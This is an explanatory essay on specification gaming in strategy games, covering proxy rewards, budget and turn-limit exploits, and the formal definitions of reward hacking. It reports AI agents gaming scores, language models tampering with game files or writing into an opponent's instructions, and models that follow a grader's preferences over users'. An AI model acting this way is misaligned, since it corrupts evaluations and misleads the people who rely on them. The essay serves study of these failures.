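# Specification gaming in strategy games with narrow scoring or resource objectives

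## What it means to game the score of a strategy game

The player of a strategy game works towards a distant result through many linked decisions, such as what to build, where to expand and when to attack. Chess and Go are strategy games, as are computer games such as *Civilization*, in which a player runs a nation over hundreds of turns. Researchers have trained and tested artificial intelligence on such games for decades, partly because the games take few resources to run and end in a result that a computer can read. Someone still has to define what counts as doing well. This may be a win, but it is often a number, such as points, gold or the value of the pieces left on the board.

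A high score does not always mean that the player did what the designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the player to achieve, whether or not they wrote it down. The *proxy objective* is the measurable quantity that earns the reward and stands in for that goal. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) draws the same distinction between an "ideal specification" and a "design specification". It adds a "revealed specification", which is what the system does when it runs. Designers often discover a bad proxy by watching this behaviour and noticing that something is wrong.

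Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The game is always in some *state*, such as the position of every unit and the money in the treasury. When the program takes an *action*, such as moving a unit, the game moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The program's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, now usually a neural network. Over many games, training adjusts the policy towards choices that bring more total reward, including later rewards. Nothing in this process refers to what the designers intended. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy optimises the reward that somebody implemented, so researchers should log the real measures of success separately from the training reward.

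### The boat that never finished

The best-known case comes from a racing game, where the gap between score and goal is visible within seconds, which is rarely so in a game about running an empire. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

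The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished the race. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course normally.

Suppose a course has *n* targets of equal value. A boat that races hits each target once, so it scores *n* times. A boat that circles in the lagoon scores three times per lap for as long as play lasts, so its score matches the racing boat's after *n*/3 laps and its lead grows with every lap after that. This advantage depends on the map as much as on the points. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that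 the agent would have learned to circle if the course had had no lagoon or a slightly different layout of targets. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the environment.

Krakovna and colleagues classify the boat as a case of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means roughly that the agent loses on leaving a position what it gained on reaching it, so a round trip earns nothing. The boat, however, gained points each time it circled the lagoon. OpenAI's account differs from the reward-shaping one: the points were the game's score, and the mistake was using that score as the reward.

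Designers accept proxies like this because a *sparse* reward comes only at the end of the game, and an untrained agent may never get that far. Dharna and colleagues explain that winning the dungeon game NetHack is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, a *dense* reward that arrives during play. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, making no progress towards the end of the game.

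Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, turned the idea into mathematics. Write T(π) for the average return of a policy π under the true reward, the one that captures the intended goal, and P(π) for its average return under the proxy. The proxy is *unhackable* if a rise in P can never bring a fall in T. It is hackable if there are two policies with

P(π₂) > P(π₁) and T(π₂) < T(π₁).

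Racing and circling are such a pair. Most practical reward functions meet this condition to some degree, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. So a mismatch on paper is weak evidence of trouble. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, argues more generally that two measures may differ without any serious defect, and that what matters is whether optimising the written one can select behaviour that violates the requirements. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, defines the failure in relation to ordinary behaviour. It occurs when pursuing a proxy tied to some familiar range of behaviour makes the system worse at the true objective outside that range. This fits the boat rather well, because among people who are trying to race, hitting more targets presumably goes with making more progress, and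 few of them would circle in the lagoon.

### Formula, turn limit, budget

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. In a strategy game, faults can therefore lie in at least three places, most obviously the scoring formula, but also the turn limit and the resource budget. If an invented empire game awards one point per city, a player covers the map with starving hamlets and never builds a library. If the game stops after turn 200, a player sells every school and granary on turn 195, because any benefit that arrives after the last turn is worth nothing. If the player has 1,000 credits to spend on a navy, they buy 1,000 one-credit rafts, because under the rules each raft absorbs a whole cannon shot.

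A turn limit makes the game end and a budget makes the sides equal, but both also determine which plans succeed. Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward, which designers generally repair by changing what earns points, from a loosely constrained environment, which they repair by changing the world in which the agent acts. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, and the all-raft navy falls on it. If the reward is for winning the battle, that may be exactly what the designers wanted to reward, and the fault, if any, is in the price of a raft. An all-raft navy is a *degenerate strategy*, one that does very well while using only a small part of the game, but this doesn't settle whether it is also specification gaming.

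### Four things that look alike

A strange way of playing may be gaming, but it may also be a good idea that nobody had thought of, a mistake, or a hack of the game's software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about programs that improve by simulated evolution, already drew some of these distinctions. It separated misspecified goals, exploited bugs and results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations. For strategy games, four questions help tell the cases apart.

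Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well but that the designers did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it in the same way, and counts the intentions of users as well as developers. The paper studies large language models, which take their task from written instructions, and for these models the term has broadened. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward, as the boat did, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task that someone has just described to it in words. Task gaming can arise without any flawed reward in training, so when a language model games its score in a strategy game, we can infer little from that alone about how its developers trained it.

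If a player who knew the rules and the purpose of the game could not have worked out that the designers would object to a strategy, it is usually fairer to call it surprising but legitimate. Dharna and colleagues report an example from Diplodocus, a Meta AI program that plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players, each running a European power before the First World War, may not talk to one another. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets in the early game, aimed them at Scandinavia and left its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, called this "extremely unintuitive", since the fleets are of little use in defence. It still worked very well. Most French players passed up their chance to attack because they did not see a Germany made up mostly of fleets as a threat. Like the raft navy, this force was lopsided towards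 one kind of unit, but nothing in the rules or purpose of Diplomacy suggests that Germany has to build armies.

Evaluators sometimes don't need to ask what a player could infer. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how it was implemented, in a way that spoils the measurement. This applies whether or not the model understood that, or should have. NIST, the standards agency that published their work, explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for a valid measurement. That seems right for deciding whether a game measures strategic skill, but it is less helpful for judging the player. The boat agent learned from the score alone and had no description of a race from which to infer anything, whereas a language model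 whose instructions include the designers' purpose has much more information.

Before concluding that a player gamed the score, an evaluator should check whether it could have scored higher. A player whose economy falls apart over the last fifty turns may be exploiting the turn limit. But if a working economy would have earned more points even under that limit, the player simply played badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that an observed failure may come from the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction of them, and should not be blamed on the objective by default. Weak play is easy to rule out for the boat, because it outscored the humans. It is harder to rule out in long strategy games, because nobody knows the best possible score. To test for it, someone has to look for a higher-scoring line from the same position or a better player under the same rules.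 Until then, a blunder remains a possible explanation.

*Tampering* means getting the result by changing or bypassing the game itself, for instance its files or its program. The question of whether a player kept to the rules arises most sharply in chess tests where language models had access to the computer running the game. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of text games built around this question. The models were given a mock file system with planted temptations, including a hidden file with the solution and, in two-player games, a file whose contents go straight into the opponent's instructions. A model that writes to the second file is trying to steer its opponent instead of outplaying it.

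Roth and colleagues also planted bugs in some of the games' code. Bugs are hard to classify because a player who triggers one with ordinary moves has altered nothing. Human players disagree about them too. *Investigating the Prominence and Severity of Bugs and Glitches Within Games* (2025) records that some people call any advantage from a bug cheating, while others say that the player is only using what is in the game. Some tournaments ban particular bugs by name, and others rely on a gentleman's agreement. Where there is no written rule, officials may be unable to do anything at the time. The simplest test is whether the player changed or bypassed the game. If legal moves can trigger a bug, using it counts as possible gaming, and whether it is gaming depends on what the designers intended.

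### Ingenuity or failure

Even when the intention is clear, the play is strong and nobody has tampered with the files, people can disagree about whether anything went wrong. Krakovna and colleagues observed that the answer depends on what one is trying to do. Someone who develops learning algorithms may use Atari video games as a benchmark to test whether an algorithm can achieve the objective it is given. For that purpose, a loophole is as good as any other route, and finding one is a sign of ingenuity. Someone who wants a task done has no use for a loophole that leaves it undone. In one experiment, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which was a clever way to increase the reward but did not stack the blocks.

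They blame the task specification, not the algorithm. They also expect the problem to grow with skill, since a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, and so end up further from the intended solution. Move 37 is at the other end of their spectrum. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, where it surprised experts and proved pivotal. They admit there is no objective way to draw the line between the flipped block and Move 37.

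Games make this worse because a legal win is normally the task itself. A stacking robot, by contrast, has a task separate from its reward function, and anyone can see whether it has built a tower. When a game's designers want a player to win by any legal means, and they reward winning, the proxy and the goal are the same and an ugly win is still a success. By that standard, the program Eurisko played well when it won wargame tournaments in the early 1980s with lopsided fleets. A win counts as gaming only if it defeats some further goal, such as realistic naval planning or a contest in which more than one kind of ship is worth building, and designers often leave such goals unwritten until they see a strange result.

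It also matters whose goal the score is meant to serve. The makers of CoastRunners presumably wanted an entertaining game, and their score may have served that purpose well. It became a problem when OpenAI used it to measure racing. In a strategy game, the publisher, the tournament organiser and the researcher who sets the reward may want different things from the same match.

Experts' discomfort with a strategy is also a poor guide to whether it games the score. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that experienced players, himself included, could probably improve their average results by copying the Diplodocus opening as Germany. He still does not play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done very well in. Diplodocus was trained towards the best average result, while Zijlstra would like a steadier one. Both approaches aim to win at Diplomacy,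 and the rules do not specify how much risk a good player should take.

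## Theory: why a fixed budget can push everything into one kind of unit

When a score adds up the value of a player's units and a single budget pays for them, the result is usually an army with only one kind of unit. Suppose a player has 100 credits to spend, and the score is the total points for the units it owns at the end.

| Unit | Cost | Points | Points per credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
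| Soldier | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Wall | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

Five soldiers use up the budget and give 45 points. Ten farmers would give 40, and twenty walls 20. Mixing units lowers the score by 0.05 points for every credit the player moves from soldiers to farmers, and by 0.25 for every credit moved from soldiers to walls.

The same holds for any price list. Let *x*ᵢ be the number of units of kind *i*, *c*ᵢ their cost and *v*ᵢ their points. Let *B* be the budget and *r* the highest ratio of points to cost on the list. Then

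score = Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = Σ (*v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ) · *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ *r* · Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ *rB*.

If units are divisible, a player who spends everything on the unit with ratio *r* scores exactly *rB*, so there is always a best plan with only one kind of unit. With whole units, some credits may be left over for another kind. With 110 credits, for example, the best plan is five soldiers and one farmer.

If the designers cut soldiers to 7 points, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on ten farmers, which score 40 points to the soldiers' 35. At 8 points, soldiers and farmers tie, and any mixture of the two that costs 100 credits scores 40. However gradually a designer lowers the value of a soldier, the best plan therefore switches from all soldiers to all farmers as the value passes 8 points.

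A second limit can make it best to buy two kinds of unit. If soldiers are still worth 7 points but there is housing for only eight people, and walls need none, ten farmers no longer fit. The best plan is then six farmers and two soldiers, for 38 points. In general, with *m* limits the player never needs more than *m* kinds of unit. If a plan has more kinds than limits, the player can swap units among those kinds without changing the use of any resource, because there are more quantities to vary than equations to satisfy. The score is a sum, so if a swap loses points, the reverse swap gains as many. The player can keep swapping in whichever direction loses nothing until one kind runs out, and can repeat this until there are no more kinds than limits.

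*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the training of a game-playing program in similar terms. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable frequencies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and a weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner. In the budget example, the corners are the empty army and the armies made up of a single kind of unit. In a whole game, a corner is a policy that never randomises, and such a policy may well build many kinds of unit. The army with only one kind of unit therefore results from the additive score and the single budget, not from optimisation in general.

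### Many cheap units or a few dear ones

Strategy games more often reward winning battles than owning soldiers, and the value of an army then depends on the combat rule. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov independently worked out the standard equations. Suppose one side has *A* units, each of which puts α enemies out of action per unit of time, and the other has *B* units with a rate of β. If every unit can aim at any enemy, then

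d*A*/d*t* = −β*B* and d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*.

α*A*² − β*B*² therefore stays constant during the battle, so the side with the larger value of unit quality times the square of unit count wins. This is Lanchester's square law. The count is squared because each additional unit adds fire and also gives the enemy one more target to destroy.

Suppose that 100 credits buy either 100 cheap units of quality 1 or 50 expensive units of quality 3. The cheap army has a strength of 1 × 100² = 10,000 and the expensive one 3 × 50² = 7,500. The difference of 2,500 stays constant during the battle, so the cheap army wins with √2,500 = 50 units left, even though each expensive unit would beat a cheap one in a duel. These equations leave out chance, which *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) sums up as "the winner always wins". A player who knows the qualities and prices can therefore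 choose its army without fighting a battle.

Lanchester's linear law instead describes fighting that *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) interprets as a series of one-on-one duels under "ancient conditions". Under this law, strength is quality times number, so the expensive army leads by 150 to 100. Each expensive unit kills three cheap ones on average before it dies, so the expensive army loses about 33 units defeating the 100 cheap ones and has about 17 left.

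On a fixed budget, the number of units a player can buy is the budget divided by the unit's cost. The best buy under the linear law is therefore the unit with the highest quality per credit, while under the square law it is the unit with the highest quality divided by the *square* of its cost. A unit that costs twice as much must have more than twice the quality to be worth buying under the linear law, and more than four times under the square law. The expensive unit has three times the quality, so the same price list makes the small elite army the degenerate strategy under the linear law and the swarm the degenerate strategy under the square law. Analysts sometimes compromise with an exponent of 1.5, at which the expensive army wins narrowly, by 1,061 to 1,000. The cheap army starts to win at an exponent of about 1.58.

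The map matters here, as it did for the boat in the lagoon. At a narrow bridge only a few units can fight at once, so extra numbers help much less. The equations also leave out much of what happens in a computer game. *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) points out that Lanchester's laws assume that each army consists of identical units and that any unit can attack any other. The second assumption is false in most real-time strategy games, because some units cannot attack flyers. Their quality against flyers is zero, so they add no strength against them however many there are.

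### Leaving something out of the score

The one-unit army is a failure when the designers care about something that the score omits or undervalues. Otherwise, it might be exactly what they wanted.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a machine's objective omits something a person cares about. The person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and all of them draw on a shared, limited budget, so increasing any one uses more of the budget. The person gives the machine a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one, and the machine optimises the proxy as far as it can.

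Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The empire of starving hamlets in the city-counting game is an example, because libraries cost money and earn no points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this may not be a bad outcome, since a person who cares very little about libraries loses very little. Their second theorem gives the condition under which optimisation must do harm. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually make it either infeasible or undesirable. If that holds, and if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough, then optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. The condition is necessary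 and sufficient for this guarantee.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. If no value can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total utility of 14.1.

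The theorem assumes that more of any attribute always uses up shared resources, and this assumption is weak for strategy games. Libraries may speed up research, and research may bring in gold. Closing a library then frees no resources in the long run, so a player rewarded only for gold has a reason to keep it open if enough turns remain for it to earn back its cost. The things at risk under the theorem are those that use resources and contribute nothing to the score, even indirectly.

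A score can also go wrong without omitting anything the designers value. The walls in the first example earned points and still got none of the budget. Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy also covers wrong weights. Suppose the designers think a soldier is worth 7 points, but the score gives 9. Five soldiers then outscore ten farmers by 45 to 40, although the designers value the soldiers at 35 and the farmers at 40, so the score is hackable.

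Some simplifications of a reward are safe. In an example from their paper, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot never earns more for a result the owner likes less. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Roughly, leaving things out of the reward is safe if together they are worth no more than any single thing left in.

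That works because there are only eight possible sets of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that it fails once the player can choose from all policies, including those that randomise. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. Even a tiny error can break this condition. Suppose a soldier is really worth 9.1 points but the score gives 9. The score and the true values never rank two armies in opposite orders if the armies are made of whole units and cost up to 100 credits. But a player who randomises can also choose a lottery that yields 2.26 farmers on average, worth 9.04 points. The score is then hackable, because it ranks the lottery above one soldier while the true values rank it below.

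Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and doesn't rate all the policies equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking, or rate them equally.

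The result is less alarming than it may sound, because the designers lose 0.06 points with the lottery and the best army is five soldiers under either set of values. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It includes even cases where a complicated plan would be excellent for the designers but scores badly, and an optimiser is unlikely to find such a plan.

### When mixed forces return

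The one-unit result holds only if every unit of a kind is worth the same. Suppose instead that the first soldier is worth 11 points and the next four are worth 9, 7, 5 and 3, because a town has a limited number of gates to guard. A farmer still costs 10 credits and is worth 4 points, so the 20 credits that buy a soldier could buy 8 points' worth of farmers. The player should therefore buy soldiers as long as the next one is worth more than 8 points. That means two soldiers and six farmers, for 44 points, and no other split of the budget scores higher. Buying only soldiers would give 35 points, and buying only farmers would give 40.

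These diminishing returns must be in the score. If they exist only in what the designers want, while the score gives the same points for every soldier, they make matters worse, because the player goes on buying soldiers long after the designers have enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list diminishing returns among the conditions that together suffice for harmful over-optimisation. They require that the benefit of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

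Mixed forces also return when units counter one another. Let archers beat spearmen, spearmen beat cavalry and cavalry beat archers, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a draw. Two players choose an army at the same time, and the opponent picks archers, spearmen and cavalry with probabilities *a*, *s* and *c*. The average results are then

- *s* − *c* for archers,
- *c* − *a* for spearmen,
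- *a* − *s* for cavalry.

These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can be exploited. They are all zero only if *a* = *s* = *c* = 1/3. If both players choose these values, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

A designer who strengthens a unit to make it more popular may instead popularise whatever beats it. If archers now win two points against spearmen and everything else stays the same, the new equilibrium is one quarter archers, one quarter spearmen and one half cavalry, because stronger archers make cavalry, their counter, more attractive.

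This equilibrium is a mixture of choices over many games, so a player may still field only cavalry in any single game. If each unit fights a randomly chosen enemy, a mixed army in the same proportions gives the same average result.

Counters also give little reason to mix units unless the opponent adapts. Against someone who always brings spearmen, the best army is all archers. Even if the opponent brings 40 percent archers and 30 percent each of spearmen and cavalry, the best reply is all cavalry, with an average gain of 0.1 points per game. A program that trains against a single scripted opponent therefore has an incentive to settle on one kind of unit, however carefully the designers balanced the game. The reason to mix also disappears if one unit beats all the others, because nothing counters it.

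### Does stronger optimisation make things worse?

Three hypothetical buyers of increasing skill use the earlier score, which gives 9 points for a soldier when the designers think 7 would be right.

| Buyer | Army for 100 credits | Score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 farmers, 2 soldiers, 4 walls | 38 | 34 |
| Better | 6 farmers, 2 soldiers | 42 | 38 |
| Perfect | 5 soldiers | 45 | 35 |

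The better buyer stops wasting money on walls, which is good on either set of values. The perfect buyer also exploits the error in the price of a soldier, so the designers lose part of that gain but still end up slightly better off than with the weak buyer.

Whether the perfect buyer is reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition depends on the policy it is compared with. The test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is whether the true reward falls below that of a chosen base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. The perfect buyer therefore counts as reward hacking if the base is the better buyer, but not if it is the weak buyer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) divides a proxy's errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones, and likewise argues that one has to consider the starting policy and the learning algorithm along with the reward.

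Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on the question. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and measured how well the agents did on the true one. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

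In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those the fall was sudden, which the researchers call a phase transition. One of these four cases concerned cars joining a motorway, where the reward was the average speed of the traffic instead of the average journey time. Agents with small networks merged the cars they controlled and slowed the others a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there. The far more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose.

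Four of the nine rewards included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm. Another four replaced or left out a consideration, and three of those did harm. The remaining reward measured speed on only part of the road, and it also did harm. This pattern fits the budget arithmetic, in which a wrong weight changes nothing until it crosses a threshold, but nine cases that the researchers constructed themselves are too few to establish a rule.

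Riverraid, the only game among the four tasks, showed no such harm from larger networks. In one version, the proxy reward favoured surviving as long as possible with as little shooting as possible, while the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which also earned points. Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane from moving at the start of the level. In another version, which penalised jerky flying too lightly, longer training first raised and later lowered the true reward. A good correlation between proxy and true reward was no protection in these experiments, since the correlation was positive in most cases, including several that went wrong.

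Later work has largely confirmed that the true score rises and then falls when training continues against one fixed proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found this pattern in language models trained to score well on a learned model of human preferences, with a "gold-standard" model standing in for the humans. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it in training on medical questions with a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers. The true score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent.

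Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely go. They let *K* stand for the distance between the trained policy and the one it started from, and *M* for the number of comparisons from which the proxy was learned. In their theory and their experiments, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

Moving further from the starting policy helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*, so ten times as much data extends the useful range of *K* by only about 2.3. This limit applies when the proxy's errors are random and come from limited data. More data would not correct a points table that lists 9 instead of 7.

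In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect very bad results from a very capable optimiser. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimising a fixed proxy over outcomes does worse than an uninformed policy unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designers want. They also prove that, with the right limit on optimisation, even a proxy with very little information can beat the uninformed policy, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their main theorem assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another, and they relax this only for groups of similar outcomes. This assumption seems too pessimistic for a strategy game, where knowing the value of four soldiers gives a fair idea of the value of five.

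Making a model more capable differs from optimising one proxy harder, and the evidence on whether more capable models game more is mixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of language models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 percent, although some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, and found that they often followed what they believed a grader preferred over what users or developers preferred. *Proxy Reward Internalization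 and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking appeared only above a certain model size in one set of coding tasks, a possible parallel to the phase transitions.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. It grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, and longer searches for a solution did not reliably close it. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but much of it is probably failure to make the parts work together, which would also explain why stronger models do better.

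Roth and colleagues built text games with planted exploits, and their results are the closest of these newer ones to strategy games. Across 21 games, gpt-5.4 and claude-sonnet-4.6 had the best combination of rarely using the exploits and often winning without them. How often a model used one kind of exploit did not predict how often it used another.

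## Theory: how turn limits change what is worth building

Many of the things a player builds in an empire game are investments that cost gold now and bring in gold later, so their value depends on how many turns are left. Suppose a farm costs 50 gold and yields 5 gold a turn, starting on the turn after the purchase, and the score is the gold in the treasury at the end. With *n* turns remaining, the farm returns 5*n* gold, so it raises the score only if more than 10 turns remain. In a 200-turn game, buying a farm on turn 189 gains 5 gold, buying it on turn 190 breaks even, and buying it on turn 195 loses 25 gold.

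Under the payback rule, a building that costs *c* and yields *y* a turn is worth buying only if the number of turns left, *n*, is greater than its payback time, *c*/*y*. A library that costs 120 gold and brings in 4 a turn has a payback time of 30 turns, so players should stop building libraries 20 turns before they stop building farms, which have a payback time of 10 turns. In a 30-turn game, nobody should build a library. Results from short and long games of Freeciv, a free game similar to *Civilization*, may therefore differ.

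Early income can also pay for further farms, which makes the best plan harder to see. Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Cookie Clicker*, analysed a browser game of that name, in which the player spends cookies on items that bake more cookies. They proved that the fastest way to reach a target number of cookies is a buying phase followed by a waiting phase. During the buying phase, the player should buy each item as soon as they can afford it, because any delay gives up some of its output. With one kind of item, no savings, an income of *G* and a target of *M*, another purchase pays exactly when

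*M*/(*G* + *y*) ≥ *c*/*y*.

In the rearranged formula, the left side is the time the player would still have to wait after the purchase, and the right side is the payback time, so this is the farm rule again. With several kinds of item, the best order of purchases is much harder to find. If purchases can happen only at fixed time steps, as in a turn-based game, the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method for every case. This is one reason it is difficult to tell a weak economy from the best possible one.

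People who write bots for programming contests often just pick a point in the game after which the bot stops building. In Halite III, ships collect a resource called halite. Halite 3's *Game Rules* set the price of a ship at 1,000 halite and the length of a game at 400 to 500 turns. StoneT2000's bot stopped building ships after 65 percent of the turns, a cut-off chosen partly by intuition and partly by running the bot against itself (*Halite III post-mortem*, 2019). In a 400-turn game, the last ships have about 140 turns left, so each must collect a little over 7 halite a turn to return the 1,000 halite spent on it.

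### Turning everything into points at the end

The rule changes if the score counts buildings as well as gold. Let a gold piece be worth 1 point at the end and a farm *v* points. Buying a farm with *n* turns left then changes the final score by

*v* + 5*n* − 50.

If *v* is 30, a farm is worth building as long as more than 4 turns remain. If *v* is 60, it is worth building even on the last turn, when it will never produce anything. A player who has kept 1,000 gold in reserve against an invasion should spend all of it on 20 farms on that turn, for 1,200 points instead of 1,000. As with the price of a soldier, the switch is abrupt: the best last move changes from buying nothing when a farm is worth 49 points to spending everything when it is worth 51.

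When only banked resources count toward the score, players turn their productive assets into points before the game ends. In a 2026 contest about trolls who tend fruit trees, a piece of wood earned four points and a fruit only one. According to the forum thread *Spring Challenge 2026 (Troll Farm)* (2026), the bot that came 15th grew a banana forest and chopped it down in the endgame. Other entrants in the same thread described a "full cash-out mode" or simply sent every troll to chop down the trees on the map. *HaliteIV Bot* describes the program that came fourth in the 2020 edition of Halite, which ranked surviving players by the halite in their bank after 400 turns. Halite grows back by 2 percent a turn where no ship is standing, so the bot guarded "plantations" for most of the game and tried to mine them out shortly before the end. In the closing turns of Halite III, StoneT2000's bot stopped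 avoiding collisions between its own ships near the shipyard, because it could bank its cargo faster that way and had no further use for the ships.

None of this is specification gaming, because everyone knew when the game would end and how the organisers would rank the players. But suppose researchers want to know who can build a lasting economy, and they stop an empire game at turn 200 only because they can't afford to run it for longer. A player who sells every granary on turn 200 then gets a high score for an empire that would starve a few turns later, which is specification gaming. The moves may be identical in the two cases, so you can't tell them apart from the game record alone. Running the game for another fifty turns would show whether the economy lasts, but someone would still have to say whether the task required it to.

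### When a cut-off is not an ending

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction for training. In a time-limited task, the agent should do as well as it can within a fixed period. In a time-unlimited task, researchers cut training games short only for convenience, for instance to show the agent more varied situations, and they want behaviour that would keep working past the cutoff.

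In a time-limited task, the agent needs to observe how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny game that lasts *T* steps. The agent can stay where it is and score 0, or jump into a trap, which earns 1 point immediately but loses 1 point on every later step. The best plan is to wait for *T* − 1 steps and then jump, much like buying farms on the last turn. An agent that can't observe the time remaining can't learn this plan, because the first and last steps look the same to it. Its best option is to stay put and score 0. More generally, such an agent learns an average of a position's early-game and late-game values, which may be wrong at both times.

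They then tested a standard training method on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input to the agent. Adding it made training more stable and improved performance on many of the tasks. In one task, a one-legged robot earned reward for travelling forward, and the agent that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which the researchers call a "photo finish". This is a good strategy if the task really ends there, but the robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

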